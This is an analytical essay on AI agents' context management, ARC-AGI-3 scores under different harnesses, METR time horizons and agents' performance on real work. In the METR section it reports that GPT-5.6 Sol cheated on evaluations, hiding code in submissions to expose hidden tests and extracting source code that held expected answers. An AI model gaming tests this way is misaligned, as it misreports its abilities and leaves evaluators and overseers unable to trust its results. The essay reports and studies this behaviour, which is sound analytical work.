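| Method | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Old messages or tool results disappear | Usually the harness, by a fixed rule |
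| Summarising, or compaction | A summary replaces a long stretch of the record | The harness usually decides when, and a model decides what to include |
| Written notes | The agent records what it may need later | The model decides what to write, and the harness keeps the notes available |
| Handing over | Another agent does part of the work with its own context window and returns a result | Either one, depending on the design |

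Each method can discard information the agent still needs. When Sinha and colleagues showed a Gemma 3 model only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer because fewer of its mistakes remained in its context. This worked because each sum needs only the latest total. With the same method, an agent working on the pricing bug would eventually lose its early findings about the cache and might test the cache again.

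Notes depend on the model's judgement about what will matter. One of the failed runs that Sinha and colleagues quote comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has to find and move objects. The run went wrong in stages:

1. The agent wrote a note for its memory that left out where it had been, what it had done there and what it had found.
2. Its later notes followed the pattern of the first and left out the same details.
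3. It therefore had no reliable record of which places it had already searched.

None of these steps would look like a serious error on its own. The agent could have recovered after the second step by noticing that its notes didn't help it choose where to look next. Another run, in a simulated online shop, ended in "an endless loop of query reformulation and paging through irrelevant results", according to the notes. That agent kept changing its search terms, just as the programmer kept changing cache settings, but never changed its approach.

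### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that tests how well an agent learns as it plays, and its results show how much context management matters. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, make a plan and correct it when the game does something unexpected. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

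An agent scores points for each level it completes, depending on how many actions it used compared with a fairly good human player:

*level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²*

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human player gets 25% for the level. The test stops an agent that uses five times as many as a typical person, so blind trial and error earns almost nothing. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human player.

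At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own context management. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning, including these:

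| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with OpenAI's context management and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

An earlier experiment suggests why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard harness handled an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and accompanying short comments, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from that record. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

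OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote roughly one-sixth as much text. It also spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and these totals don't separate the effects of the two changes. But ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with these results.

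### What the gap shows about the model

Both Astra scores come from the same model playing the same set of games, so the lower score can't mean that the model was incapable of working out the games it failed. OpenAI's context management is also a general feature of its products and contains no hints about particular games.

A harness that does contain such hints can supply much of the reasoning that the model would otherwise have to do. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while studying a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without that harness. Strands Agents, which makes a general harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The foundation advises against treating self-reported scores as evidence of progress toward AGI. It has shown that a harness can score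 100% on the public games just by replaying moves that people made.

Astra's lower score still shows that it was worse at choosing what to keep than at playing the games. The standard harness let it write notes and carry them forward, so it could have recorded everything it needed. ARC Prize found these notes unusually precise, with a compact shorthand for objects, rules and unfinished plans, but they were a poor substitute for Astra's earlier reasoning. On a long project, a person or a harness may have to make up for this weakness.

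One could object that this test of memory is unfair, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and a person who forgot her thoughts after every move would also play badly. Burnell and colleagues, who want to evaluate whole systems, could credit the model and its harness with the higher score. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, but it also thinks it's worth asking how well a model performs with its developer's own tools.

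Neither score measures how well Astra drops a wrong idea. With OpenAI's context management and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. It could have done this by recovering quickly from wrong guesses or by rarely making any. To tell these apart, researchers could find when the game first contradicts the agent's theory, then count how many more actions the agent bases on that theory. They could also change a rule halfway through a level, as the examiner does in the card-sorting test.

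Models have improved, but using different harnesses can exaggerate the progress. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but doesn't claim it is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Time horizons

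The ARC Prize Foundation designed its games to take a person about 20 minutes at most. METR measures performance on longer work by comparing models with skilled people on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, though the model may finish them much faster. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It later estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is about the longest it could reliably measure with its tasks.

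In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, because the model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

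| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but nobody knows whether it could have. Leaving the cheats out removes all the data for some of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

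Cheating also makes it harder to tell whether an agent can change course. The model may have looked for the hidden tests from the start, or it may have tried an honest method first and switched when it found that the method was failing. Only in the second case did it monitor and redirect its plan, though in a way that nobody wanted. The three estimates can't show which happened, but a record of the model's actions might.

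METR has since used other tests. In September, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 using five tasks, including both a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information on the update's findings. GPT-6 Astra can apparently finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is a little slower than METR's January estimate, although the update also includes longer tasks. No model reached the standard on work that requires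 judgement.

A long horizon is indirect evidence that an agent can recover from mistakes. Suppose a week's work takes an agent 2,000 steps. If it couldn't correct anything, it could make only about one mistake in 2,900 steps and still succeed half the time. It seems more likely that agents catch some of their mistakes, but a success rate doesn't show how many. METR's software tasks also tend to give clear signs of failure, such as a crash, and an agent may do much worse without them.

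### When people redirect the work

Results from real work are less impressive. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Counting failed tasks, the share that the agents completed alone would be even smaller. An intervention could mean answering a quick question or getting the agent out of a dead end, and only the second would require a person to change the agent's plan. Either way, a time horizon that counted all these tasks as successes would overstate how long the agents can work without help.

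Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than people had predicted from METR's results. Naam blames the way researchers build tests. Researchers need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and these tend to be tidier than ordinary work.

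The internal figures could understate progress, because employees may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve. Still, Naam's explanation fits the finding by Li and colleagues that models check their work much less on open-ended problems.

Another test, GDPx, uses more realistic working conditions. The research company SemiAnalysis announced it in November 2026, with tasks from 11 fields and a limit of eight hours per task. In the finance tasks, for example, agents must search thousands of files for what they need. According to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 12% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 9.6%, and every model scored zero in law.

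These scores don't show that the agents stuck to failing plans. Safety filters blocked some of the work in cybersecurity and biology, and an agent can also fail because it lacks knowledge or runs out of time. The low scores don't directly contradict METR's horizons, which are based on the time a person would need, because eight hours is the agent's time limit. The agents ran in their own developers' harnesses, so an unfamiliar harness can't be the main reason for the low scores, though it might be for Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3.

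An agent can do every step competently and still fail at the overall task, and research tasks show this most clearly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

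Two cases are very few, and the original authors may have favored their own approach. The rejections also don't show when the work went wrong, or whether an agent ever had reason to doubt its plan. A person supervising such a project could ask for its main conclusion after the first day and judge whether it was worth pursuing. An agent working alone would have to make this check itself, even while its programs were running without errors.
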